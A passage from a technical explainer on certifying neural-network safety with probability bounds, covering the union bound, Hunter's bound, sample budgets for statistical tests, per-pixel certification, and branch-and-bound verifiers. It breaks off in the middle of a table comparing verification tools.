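### Why the hardness proof does not affect ten properties

The number of unknowns doubles with each added property, and a faster method may not exist. In *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021), Boros and Lee listed several signs that the problem is hard but noted that these were not a definitive proof.

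Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra proved in 2026 that computing either end of the best interval is NP-hard, even when the input contains only the probabilities of single events and of pairs of events, and these are known to be consistent. A method that stayed fast as the number of events grew would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

For the lower end, Kaski and colleagues translate a graph colouring problem into events. They give each of a graph's n points an event of probability 1/n and require that events of connected points never happen together. Several events can therefore happen together only if no two of their points are connected, which is also the condition for giving those points the same colour. The smallest possible probability of the union is the graph's fractional chromatic number, a standard measure of how many colours it needs,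 divided by n. The fractional chromatic number of a ring of five points is 2.5, so the union of its five events, each of probability 0.2, has probability at least 0.5.

A safety certificate depends on the upper end. The proof for that end shows that a fast method for computing it could also decide whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other, which is another NP-hard problem.

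The theorem describes how the work grows with the number of events, so it has little bearing on a small fixed number. For ten properties, the program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 unknowns and 56 equations: one for the total, ten for the properties and 45 for the pairs. That is small for a linear programming solver. Boros and Lee solved the exact program for up to 18 events, or about 262,000 unknowns.

They did so to measure the errors of approximations that need less computation. On their test cases with ten events, an earlier approximation gave upper limits that averaged 8.8% above the best possible one, and their improved version averaged 6.5% above it. With 18 events, the errors were 16.6% and 13.7%. There is no reason to accept such errors for ten properties, because the best possible limit can be computed exactly. For fifty, the exact program would have about 10¹⁵ unknowns, but Hunter's bound would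 only require sorting 1,225 overlaps.

### A test on AI agents

Published examples of such certificates for AI systems are rare. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) computed one in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* for groups of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks. The agents handled retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code checked whether each agent's output met a list of requirements.

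One of their experiments shows how large overlaps can be. Two agents running the same model, Mistral Small, worked in sequence on 6,000 tasks. The agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks, and both failed on 36.3%. The union bound gives a lower bound of 23.4% on how often both succeed. Both actually succeeded on 59.7% of the tasks, which is also the result of subtracting the overlap from the sum of the two failure rates before applying the bound.

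For the certificate, four agents running that model received the same 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues then calculated the lower bound on joint success that they could have certified without observing that result. They put a confidence interval around each measured success rate and used Hailperin's program to find the smallest probability of joint success that fits all the intervals. At 95% confidence, the four single-agent and six pairwise success rates gave a lower bound of 0.2455. Adding the joint success rates of the four possible groups of three agents raised the bound to 0.4116.

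Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the pairs alone would put the probability of joint success between 0.5077 and 0.5565, and the triples would narrow this to between 0.5272 and 0.5342. The triples would raise the lower end by only 0.02, whereas they raise the certified floor by 0.166.

Hunter's bound helps to explain why pairwise rates lose so much. Let pᵢ be the success rate of agent i and pᵢⱼ the rate at which i and j both succeed. Two agents fail together with probability 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + pᵢⱼ. Putting this into Hunter's bound for four agents in a chain gives

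P(all succeed) ≥ p₁₂ + p₂₃ + p₃₄ − p₂ − p₃.

With 717 tasks, each of these five rates has an error margin of about 0.05. If all five err in the unfavourable direction, the loss is about 0.26, the difference between 0.5077 and 0.2455.

Measuring another rate also widens the intervals for the others, because all the intervals share the same 5% chance of error. Measuring more rates can therefore lower the floor in principle. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the 5% among all 14 rates from the start, though the division lowers the pairwise floor slightly, to 0.2357.

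This method was unnecessary in the experiment because all four agents had worked on the same tasks, so one could count the 382 joint successes directly. A standard calculation from that count gives a lower bound of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count whenever it is available and intend the linear program for cases where nobody has run the complete system.

These results warrant caution because the lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the software under test. The size of the improvement also may not carry over to a flight controller with rare violations, since the agents tested fail on nearly 40% of their tasks.

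### When the extra probabilities are worth certifying

For ten properties, the union bound needs ten certified limits. Hunter's bound needs those ten plus nine more, and the linear program can use the same ten plus up to 45 more. The exact formula needs all 1,023 joint probabilities.

The first nine overlaps usually improve the bound the most for the work of certifying them. Finding a good tree doesn't require certifying all 45. One can run the network on random inputs to estimate the overlaps, choose a tree with Kruskal's algorithm, and then certify only the nine overlaps on it. Poor estimates will make the certificate weaker than it could have been, but it will still be valid.

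The improvement depends on how much the violations overlap. The table shows the upper bound on the failure probability for ten properties that each fail with probability 1%, assuming every pair in the tree has the same overlap.

| Overlap of each pair in the tree | Union bound | Hunter's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% (as for independent violations) | 10% | 9.91% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5.5% |
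| 0.9% | 10% | 1.9% |

If violations are independent or nearly so, nine additional proofs improve the certificate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The extra proofs are worthwhile only if a large share of each property's violations also violate another property.

The probabilities that three properties fail together can improve the bound further. *Probability Bounds with Cherry Trees* builds a graph in which each new point connects to two existing ones, and the resulting bound is at least as good as Hunter's. For ten properties, it uses 17 overlaps and eight triples. The bound adds the triple probabilities, so it needs upper limits on them. In the example with A, B and C, proving that all three fail together with probability at most 0.007 would lower the bound from 0.035 to 0.032.

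These extra proofs take computing time that could otherwise be used to tighten the limits on single properties. Lowering one uᵢ by 0.1 percentage points improves the certificate as much as raising one ℓᵢⱼ in the tree by the same amount. In the earlier example of ten violation probabilities between 0.2% and 0.5%, the union bound can never certify more than 98%. Suppose further computation shows that each probability is 0.2%. To certify 99%, the nine overlaps in the tree would have to average at least 0.11%, so properties that are neighbours in the tree would have to share, on average, more than half of their violations.

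Sampling can quickly show whether overlaps of that size are plausible. If they are, the proof will identify regions of inputs where the network breaks two safety rules at once, and an engineer may then prefer to retrain the network.

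## What does the union bound cost when guarantees come from sampling?

Testing a network on random inputs can support a claim such as "the violation probability is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence". Let ε be the highest violation probability the tester will tolerate on the inputs the network receives in use, here 0.1%. Let δ be the tolerated chance, here 5%, that the test samples drawn give a misleading result. For example, the samples might contain no violations even though the network's violation probability exceeds ε.

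The union bound applies to both. Suppose tests give limits u₁, …, uₙ on the violation probabilities of n properties, and limit i is wrong with chance at most δᵢ. Then

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σu, with confidence at least 1 − Σδ.

A bound that a verifier has proved adds nothing to Σδ. To certify with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of violating at least one of n properties is at most ε, the usual method is to certify each property with failure probability at most ε/n and confidence 1 − δ/n. Dividing ε by n increases the number of samples needed by a very different amount than dividing δ by n.

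### Why confidence is cheap

As in the earlier example with 3,000 inputs, suppose a property passes only if none of N independent samples violates it. If its violation probability exceeds ε, it passes this zero-failure test with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives

N = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

Each additional clean sample multiplies δ, the chance of being misled, by 1 − ε, so δ shrinks exponentially. At ε = 1%, about 229 more samples make δ ten times smaller, while reducing ε to 0.1% for the same δ takes about ten times as many samples.

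Dividing δ among n properties therefore adds about ln(n)/ε samples, while dividing ε multiplies the sample count by about n. The table shows how many samples each property needs for ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Properties | Dividing δ only | Dividing ε only | Dividing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| 4 | 1,513 | 5,520 | 6,074 |
| 10 | 1,604 | 13,809 | 16,111 |
| 100 | 1,833 | 138,149 | 184,198 |

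Dividing only δ gives a 1% limit for each property, with all the limits holding at once. For ten properties these limits add up to 10%, so this does not give the joint certificate we want.

### Scenario optimisation for one condition

Anderson and Sojoudi divide both budgets in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. Their method needs a way to sample from the input distribution, but not a formula for it. For a half-space aᵀy + b ≥ 0, they call aᵀy + b the safety level of the output y, and an output is safe if its safety level is not negative.

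The tester chooses a family of sets, such as all balls in the output space, then draws N inputs and computes their outputs. An optimiser looks for the ball that contains all N outputs and whose worst point has the highest possible safety level. Researchers call this scenario optimisation, because a finite number of sampled scenarios takes the place of a condition on a probability. Provided the optimisation problem is convex, it is enough to draw

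N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + p)

samples. With confidence 1 − δ, the ball then contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε. Here p is the number of adjustable values that describe the set. A disc in the plane has three: two for its centre and one for its radius. If every point of the ball is safe, the network is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

Anderson and Sojoudi tried this on a system of ten connected nodes controlled by a neural network. Each link in the controller's communication graph had a 20% chance of failing. The state of the first node had to be at least −0.05 after 20 time steps. For ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 581 samples. The worst safety level in the resulting disc was 0.0058, so the certificate succeeded.

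### From one half-space to a polyhedron

For a safe set with n half-spaces, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set ε′ = ε/n and δ′ = δ/n.
2. For each half-space, draw N′ = (2/ε′) × (ln(1/δ′) + p) new samples and find the best ball for that half-space.
3. Take the intersection of the n balls.
4. Compute the lowest safety level in the intersection, over all n conditions.

The proof uses the union bound twice. If every ball meets its guarantee, a random output falls outside any given ball with probability at most ε/n, so it falls outside the intersection with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one ball fails to meet its guarantee is at most n × δ/n = δ.

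For a safe set with n half-spaces, the number of samples per half-space grows as n log n. Since Anderson and Sojoudi require new samples for every half-space, the total grows as n² log n. They warn that the total may become prohibitive when there are many half-spaces, and suggest replacing the safe set with a simpler polyhedron inside it.

In their example, they added the condition that the first node's state must not exceed 0. Each of the two conditions then needed 1,217 samples, or 2,434 in total, about four times as many as before. The two conditions never fail together, because no number is both below −0.05 and above 0, so the sum of their violation probabilities is exactly the probability that at least one fails. Dividing ε requires more samples even when there is no double counting.

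The half-spaces don't each need new samples, because Anderson and Sojoudi's proof requires only the union bound, which holds even if one unlucky draw spoils several balls at once. All n half-spaces can therefore share one set of N′ samples, and the total grows as n log n. Independent samples would allow a slightly larger share of δ for each half-space, but for n = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the increase is less than one part in a million.

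### An example with four conditions

If the tester only wants to know whether the network is safe, the family of sets can consist of half-spaces instead of balls. Anderson and Sojoudi show that the optimisation then reduces to finding the lowest safety level among the samples, and that p = 1 is enough. The table compares this method with simpler tests for a safe set with four half-spaces, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶.

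| Procedure | Total samples |
|---|---|
| Anderson and Sojoudi's formula, new samples for each condition | 51,848 |
| The same formula, shared samples | 12,962 |
| Zero-failure test, dividing ε and δ, shared samples | 6,074 |
| Zero-failure test, dividing only ε, shared samples | 5,520 |
| Zero-failure test of all four conditions at once | 1,375 |

Replacing a general formula with an exact calculation lowers the figure from 12,962 to 6,074. Let r be the level that a random output falls below with probability ε′. The lowest sampled level lies above r only if all N samples do, which happens with probability (1 − ε′)ᴺ, the same expression as for the zero-failure test.

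The tester can use 5,520 samples if it issues a certificate only when all four conditions pass. If the network's probability of violating at least one condition is above 1%, then some condition has a violation probability above 0.25%. A false certificate requires that condition to pass its test, which happens with probability at most δ, regardless of the other three results. The tester needs to divide δ only if it also wants to report separate limits or keep whichever conditions pass.

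In the last row, a sample counts as a failure if it violates any of the four conditions. This leaves a single event with one probability, so nothing has to be divided among the conditions. The test takes 1,375 samples however many conditions there are, and it counts an input that violates several of them only once.

Anderson and Sojoudi's framework allows this shortcut. They say in a footnote that one can treat a further function of the outputs as part of the network. If that function is the minimum of the four safety levels, the polyhedron becomes a single half-space. Their longer procedure also provides a region that probably contains the output, but a safety certificate doesn't need it.

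Dividing ε therefore wastes samples whenever one set of samples can test every property. One set can do this even when the properties have different input regions. The tester draws inputs from the common input distribution and checks each one against the properties that apply to it. An input outside every region passes automatically, without running the network.

### Larger tests are harder to pass

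Dividing ε also makes a good network more likely to fail the test. Suppose the network violates at least one of the four conditions on 0.1% of inputs, a tenth of the allowed rate. The chance of seeing no violation is about 25% in 1,375 samples and about 0.2% in 6,074.

A tester can avoid this by allowing some failures, as long as the number is fixed before the test. With five failures allowed, the joint test needs about 2,530 samples at the same ε and δ, and the network in this example would pass about 96% of the time.

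### One number for the whole safe set

The tool *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) already works with a single event. It describes the safe set with a signed distance, which is negative for outputs inside the set and positive for outputs outside it. For an intersection of several sets, the largest of their signed distances has the correct sign. SAVER computes the signed distance of every sampled output and takes the maximum. If the maximum is not positive, the certificate succeeds. Otherwise, the maximum shows how far the safe set would have to expand.

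The program's scenario formula is

N ≥ (1/ε) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/δ) + 1).

For the example with four conditions, this gives 2,344 samples. That is more than the 1,375 from the exact calculation, but the number of half-spaces does not appear in the formula.

The toolbox also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an estimated probability distribution. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network whose output had to stay within 20,000 units of the origin with probability 99.9%. At 99.9% confidence, scenario optimisation needed 12,510 samples and the method based on the inequality needed 3,800,452.

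The inequality needs so many samples because the number grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the error of the estimate. But it also estimates the whole distribution of distances and still gives a useful answer when some samples fail. It allowed a much smaller safe set, with a radius of about 767 instead of 16,221. The guarantee for that set is only 99.8%, because 99.9% of the samples lay inside it and the estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points.

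### When testers have to divide ε

Suppose four teams each test one property on their own samples. They can still avoid dividing ε if their samples are independent and they publish their counts. If the four violation probabilities add up to more than ε, the chance that all four teams see no failures in N samples each is at most

(1 − ε/4)⁴ᴺ.

For ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, each team needs 1,380 samples, or 5,520 in total. If each team instead certified its own limit of ε/4 with confidence 1 − δ/4, the four would need 24,296 in total. Independent samples help here because the calculation multiplies the chances of four separate clean results. A single shared set would still need far fewer samples, at 1,375.

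The division is unavoidable when the teams supply only their final limits. A manufacturer may, for example, receive "at most 0.25%" from each supplier and never see the test data. Each supplier then has to know its share before it starts testing.

Equal shares are a poor choice if some tests need much more compute than others. If each sample for property i takes cᵢ units of compute, the total is roughly proportional to Σ cᵢ/εᵢ, which is lowest when each share εᵢ is proportional to the square root of cᵢ. If one of four properties needs a simulator that uses 100 times as much compute per run, this rule gives that property ten times the share of each other property and reduces total compute by about 59% compared with equal shares.

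Combining tests with proofs also requires dividing the allowed failure probability ε, because a proven bound comes with no samples to pool. If the overall target is 1% and a verifier has shown that one property fails with probability at most 0.4%, a joint test of the remaining properties has to show that the probability of any of them failing is at most 0.6%. This splits ε into only two parts, however many properties there are.

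Limits on failure probability under different input distributions cannot validly be added, even if ε is divided. When all the properties must hold under each of several possible distributions, such as daytime and night-time traffic, Anderson and Sojoudi draw separate samples from each distribution and divide only δ. ε can stay whole because the network faces one distribution at a time, so its failure probabilities under different distributions do not add up. With four distributions, the zero-failure test takes 1,513 samples from each at the same ε and δ.

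### Two million claims about one image

Image segmentation shows how far a tester can divide δ. A segmentation network assigns a label to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) certified such networks in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* by running them on many copies of an image with random noise added. If a pixel receives the same label with probability above a threshold τ, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the pixel's majority label. For τ = 0.75 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the guarantee covers total changes of up to 0.17.

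The probability has to be estimated from samples, so each pixel needs its own statistical test. Street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset have 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. With a 0.1% chance of error per pixel, an image could have about 2,000 false claims on average. The Bonferroni correction applies the union bound to these errors by dividing δ, the tolerated chance of any error, by the number of tests.

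Each claim concerns one pixel, and the pixels' failure probabilities are not added together, so only δ has to be divided. If a pixel gets the same label in every noisy copy of the image, certifying it at τ = 0.75 and δ = 0.1% takes 25 copies when it is the only pixel and 75 when it is one of 2.1 million. All the pixels can share the same copies, since one run of the network labels the whole image.

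With 300 copies, the formula implies that no pixel can pass at a threshold above about 0.931. This fits the experiments by Fischer and colleagues, in which the share of correctly certified pixels fell gradually up to a threshold of 0.92 and then dropped suddenly.

A joint test, which was the best choice for four safety conditions, works badly here. It would treat the labels of the whole image as one answer, so a single unstable pixel could prevent a certificate. If each of 100 pixels is independently wrong 1% of the time, the whole image is right only 37% of the time. Fischer and colleagues therefore tested the pixels separately and left the unstable ones unlabelled. A joint test suits safety rules because certifying only some of them is usually not enough.

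Holm's correction accepts at least as many claims as Bonferroni's. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the claim were only just false. Holm's method sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1), and so on, accepting claims until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

The thresholds become less strict, but the chance of accepting any false claim is still at most δ. Suppose m of the N claims are false. Before the method accepts its first false claim, it has accepted at most the N − m true ones, so the threshold at that point is at most δ/m. By the union bound, the chance that any of the m false claims has a p-value that small is at most δ. This argument also holds when the tests are dependent.

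The measured benefit of Holm's correction was small. On Cityscapes, it raised the share of correctly certified pixels by at most about 0.2 percentage points when the network processed images at a single scale. When the network combined several scales, that share rose by 1.25 points and the share of unlabelled pixels fell by 1.7 points. On a second dataset, Pascal Context, the correction made no measurable difference. Most pixels were either clearly stable or clearly unstable, so a slightly different threshold changed few decisions. Fischer and colleagues still recommend Holm's method in most cases because it adds only about 0.1 seconds of computing time per image, which is negligible compared with the sampling time.

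Sharing samples is not always possible. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) divide an image into cells and use a different noise distribution for each, with less noise near the pixels they are labeling. Noisy copies made for one cell cannot be reused for another, so a grid of six cells needs six sets of samples.

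An attacker has to choose one change for the whole image. Certifying each pixel separately allows a different worst-case change for each pixel, so it can overcount the labels the attacker can alter. Schuchardt and colleagues address this with an optimisation program that bounds how many labels a single change can alter.

### Guarantees for every neuron

A more recent method combines statistical guarantees for the neurons inside a network. Many verifiers based on bound propagation need a range for the value that enters each ReLU, and the ranges they compute are often much too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges from random inputs and passes them to an ordinary verifier. This gives tighter limits on the output, but they may be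 wrong if any neuron's range is too narrow, so the guarantees for all m neurons have to hold at the same time.

In one version, each neuron's range runs from its lowest to its highest sampled value. The aim is that, with confidence ψ, the final limit is correct for at least a fraction R of the inputs. With m neurons, each range may miss at most a fraction (1 − R)/m of the inputs, and this must hold with confidence ψ^(1/m). For R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, the formula gives 4,603 samples for one neuron and 23,948 each for four. The total for four is 95,792 because the proof multiplies probabilities and so relies on separate samples for every neuron.

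For a joint confidence of ψ over m neurons, the union bound would require a confidence of 1 − (1 − ψ)/m for each neuron. This raises the number of samples from 23,948 to 23,963, but it lets all the neurons share them.

The formula also overstates confidence, because it accounts for only one end of a range. When both ends are included, 4,603 samples give a single neuron a confidence of about 94%. In a worked example with four hidden neurons, Marzari and colleagues use 10,000 samples and report a confidence of at least 99%, but their own formula gives about 71%.

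Checking all the neurons at once does little to reduce the number of samples here, because the samples determine the ranges. Four neurons have eight adjustable endpoints, and Anderson and Sojoudi's formula with p = 8 gives 25,211 samples without dividing either budget. A joint test saves many more samples for safety properties because their limits are fixed before sampling starts.

The other version of PT-LiRPA is meant to cover every input in the region, so it has no ε to divide. It widens each end of each neuron's range by a margin estimated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. If each end has probability at most p of being wrong, the union bound gives a confidence of 1 − 2mp for all m neurons, without assuming the errors are independent. These probabilities are approximate because they rely on a theorem about very large samples and an estimate of how the extreme values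 are distributed.

Dividing δ widens the margins substantially in this version. For small p, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/p, so doubling the number of neurons about doubles the margin each one needs. In a test on a handwriting classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, PT-LiRPA gave tighter output limits than the established verifier α-CROWN for values of 1 − p up to 0.995, and looser ones above that. But at p = 0.005, the joint confidence 1 − 2mp falls to zero with 100 neurons. A joint confidence of 99% for 1,000 neurons requires p = 0.000005.

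This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, for which Marzari and colleagues report a joint confidence of at least 99%. In that comparison, PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as the older verifier CROWN could.

Branch and bound adds more chances of error. PT-LiRPA can split the input region into parts and draw new samples for each, and Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of 1 − 2mp for the whole run. If the network has a counterexample, the program wrongly reports that the network is safe only if it certifies some part containing that counterexample. After d rounds of splitting, it may have examined d + 1 such parts, one inside another, each with its own estimated ranges. The union bound then gives a confidence of only 1 − 2m(d + 1)p.

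## Can a verifier bound the probability of the whole conjunction directly?

A tester doesn't need a union bound, because it can check each random input against all the properties at once. A verifier can also avoid the union bound if it treats "all the properties hold" as a single requirement and bounds the probability of meeting it. Several well-known methods don't do this, because they handle only one half-space at a time.

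### A linear bound for one half-space

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers under random noise. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. The correct class beats that rival when g(x) > 0.

The function g is complicated, but bound propagation can find a linear function that never exceeds it on a given input region:

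g(x) ≥ Ax + d

Wherever Ax + d is positive, g(x) is positive too. For a random input X from that region, it follows that

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(AX + d > 0).

The right-hand side involves only a linear function of the input, so it is much easier to compute. If X is Gaussian, for example, AX + d is Gaussian as well, although one then has to subtract the probability that X falls outside the region where the linear bound is valid. If the noise on each input is independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, there is a simple formula:

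P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

Here μ, which must be positive, is the value of Ax + d at the noise-free input, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of A.

A worst-case proof covers every possible input, so it has to allow for noise that pushes every pixel in the worst direction, which random noise rarely does. For an image with 784 pixels and equal coefficients of size a, such a proof needs μ to exceed 784aε, while the formula gives a probability of 99.99% once μ reaches about 120aε. The measured gains were smaller, partly because the linear bound becomes looser as ε grows. At 99.99%, Weng and colleagues certified noise up to about 1.8 times as large as the worst-case verifier CROWN could, and about 3.5 times as large as the worst-case verifier CNN-Cert could. The 99.99%, which they call a confidence, is a probability over the noise and does not come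 from test samples.

The delivery cart shows how much linear bounds can vary in quality. Where the braking rule applies, x₂ − x₁ is at least 0.4, so the ReLU changes nothing and the brake command is exactly x₂ − x₁. The linear bound is then exact and gives the true violation probability of 0.5%.

The steering command is harder. At speeds of 0.6 or more, 1 − x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 0.4, so the ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others. The best straight line above it gives

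steering ≤ (2/7) × (2 − x₁ − x₂),

which guarantees a command of at most 0.2 only when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.3. The inputs that remain hold 20% of the probability, so the certified bound is 20%, ten times the true value. The method is sound but incomplete, and running it for longer doesn't help.

### Several half-spaces, one at a time

In a ten-class classifier, the predicted class must outscore nine others, and the theorem of Weng and colleagues covers one of these comparisons at a time. If each margin is positive with probability at least 99.99%, the union bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same with probability at least 99.91%. Raising that guarantee to 99.99% requires cutting each margin's allowed failure probability to a ninth. The exponential formula achieves this when μ is about 11% larger, so the union bound loses fairly little here.

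In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022), Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues try to compute the distribution of the network's output. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the average of e^(itX) for every number t, and it determines the distribution of X. They compute how it changes through a linear layer with a simple formula, and through a ReLU with an integral. An inverse transform then gives the probability that the output lies in a half-space.

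They say that the method extends easily to polyhedra "by analyzing each half-space independently". This gives one probability per half-space, not the probability that all the conditions hold. Without further information about overlaps, one still has to apply a union bound.

The individual probabilities are also estimates, so a union bound over them is not a certificate. The method multiplies the characteristic functions of different neurons, which is correct only if the neurons are independent, as *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) points out. On random networks with ten hidden neurons, the average error was about 2 percentage points with settings that took 19 seconds per network, and about 10 points with settings that took 0.03 seconds. However, the method works for inputs with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance.

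Methods based on linear bounds could avoid the final sum. Each linear bound is positive on a half-space of inputs, and all the margins are positive on the intersection of these half-spaces. The probability of that intersection is a joint certificate without double counting. For the cart, the inputs that violate the braking rule all lie among the 20% that the steering bound does not certify, so the joint certificate would be 80% instead of 79.5%. However, the probability of a general polyhedron has no simple formula, even if the inputs are Gaussian.

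### Proving every property on the same inputs

The ellipsoid method of Fazlyab and colleagues doesn't need a union bound either. They look for an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least p and on which the network is always safe. If a verifier proves ten properties on the same ellipsoid, all ten hold whenever the input falls inside it. With p = 99%, all ten hold together with probability at least 99%, whereas a union bound over ten separate 99% guarantees would give only 90%.

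The proofs can use ellipsoids of different sizes if they have the same centre and shape. The smallest ellipsoid lies inside all the others, so its probability is a lower bound on the probability that all the properties hold.

However, the ellipsoid must not contain any violations. Suppose the input has a standard normal distribution and the network fails only on inputs between 0.10 and 0.11. The network is safe with probability 99.6%, but the largest safe interval centred on the mean runs from −0.10 to 0.10 and has a probability of just 8%.

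Checking an ellipsoid is NP-hard in general, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU y = max(0, x) with the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, and combine these into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This method is also sound but incomplete, and it needs a lot of memory. When Wang and Tsiotras tried it on classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, it ran out of memory on every problem.

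### Turning the conjunction into one number

A verifier that can bound one number can also handle a conjunction. Give each property i a margin mᵢ(x) that is nonnegative exactly when the property holds, and define

m(x) = min(m₁(x), …, mₙ(x)).

The minimum is nonnegative exactly when every margin is, so P(m(X) ≥ 0) is the probability that all the properties hold.

An input region can be part of the margin, since a property holds automatically outside its region. For the cart, the two margins are

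braking: max(x₁ − 0.2, 0.6 − x₂, brake − 0.5)
steering: max(0.6 − x₂, 0.2 − steering)

For instance, the steering margin is positive if the speed is below 0.6 or the steering command is below 0.2. These formulas can be wrong only on the edge of a region, such as at a speed of exactly 0.6, and the edges have probability zero.

PV, the branch-and-bound program of Boetius and colleagues, accepts margins that contain minimums and maximums. They use a minimum to handle a conjunction when they check whether a network treats two groups of people fairly. The check requires, among others, the probability that an applicant both belongs to the disadvantaged group and gets a positive decision from the network.

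PV can apply the union bound as well, because a requirement may be a formula that combines several probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that property i holds, the union bound certifies a target η when

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≥ η.

Given this formula, the program runs n separate calculations. Given the minimum, it runs one.

### Splitting the inputs into boxes

As with a single property, PV divides the inputs into boxes and keeps a safe total and an unsafe total. A box now counts as safe if the lower limit on m is at least 0, and as unsafe if the upper limit is below 0. The program starts with the undecided boxes with the highest probability. If it cannot settle a box, it splits that box in two along one input.

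At every stage, the total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability that all the properties hold together. The boxes don't overlap, so their probabilities add exactly, and an input that violates three properties is counted only once. Any gap between the bound and the true probability comes from undecided boxes.

Suppose the input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Property A fails above 0.90, and property B fails between 0.85 and 0.95. Each has a violation probability of 0.10, so the union bound gives 0.20. At least one property fails whenever the input is above 0.85, so the true probability of a violation is 0.15.

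The table shows what happens if the program halves every undecided box in each round and computes the exact range of each margin on each box.

| Round | Safe total | Unsafe total | Undecided | Limits on the probability of any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
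| 5 | 0.8438 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.125 to 0.1563 |
| 6 | 0.8438 | 0.1406 | 0.0156 | 0.1406 to 0.1563 |

The upper limit is below 0.20 after four rounds, and both limits approach 0.15.

Round 3 makes no progress because of the box from 0.875 to 1. Every input in it violates A or B, but neither property fails on the whole box, so the limits on the two margins cannot show that the conjunction fails throughout it. One more cut produces a box where B always fails and a box where A always fails.

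After that, the program only has to locate the border at 0.85, because the inputs on both sides of the borders at 0.90 and 0.95 are unsafe. Separate runs for A and B would have to locate all three borders. A joint run can therefore need fewer boxes than the separate runs combined, although each box takes more work because the program has to bound every margin.

PV is sound if its bound propagation is. The completeness proof also requires that the limits on m converge to the true value as a box shrinks, that the program keep cutting along every input, and that it eventually pick every box that has positive probability. It also assumes that the probability of the margin being exactly zero is zero. This assumption can fail for ReLU networks, whose outputs are often constant over large regions. The cart's steering command is exactly 0 on half of all inputs, so requiring it to be at most 0 would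 give a margin of exactly zero there. Boetius and colleagues suggest tightening such a requirement slightly.

The cutting rule that worked best in the experiments estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bounds. The proof doesn't cover this rule, but it does cover a version that instead cuts the longest edge at every k-th level, and that version was about as fast.

On the problems that both could solve from an older fairness benchmark with two or three inputs, PV's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the earlier verifier FairSquare. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from US census data, in which a network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. PV solved the versions with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each, but the version with eight inputs took more than an hour. Network size made little difference to the running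 time, even at 10,000 neurons. However, the larger networks were no better at the task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

### Using samples to choose the boxes

Halving boxes can waste time on regions far from any border. Li and colleagues use random inputs to decide where to cut. Their method takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on sample inputs from it. If both safe and unsafe outputs appear, it draws more samples and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the border of the safe set. It uses these to build a regression tree, which repeatedly splits data by comparing one variable with a threshold. The leaves of the tree are the new boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls.

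CROWN then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe. The method uses the samples only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow it down but cannot make the certificate wrong.

Since the safe set can be a polyhedron, one run can cover all of its half-spaces without a union bound. A box counts as safe if CROWN shows that every inequality holds throughout the box, and as unsafe if CROWN shows that some inequality fails throughout the box. This is the same test as for the minimum of the margins.

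Li and colleagues compared their method with an earlier tool, ProbStar, on the rocket-landing networks, which have nine inputs. The table shows how much probability each tool left undecided in four test cases and how long it took to run.

| Network and property | ProbStar, undecided | ProbStar, time | Hull method, undecided | Hull method, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right tilt | 72% | 141 s | 65% | 34 s |
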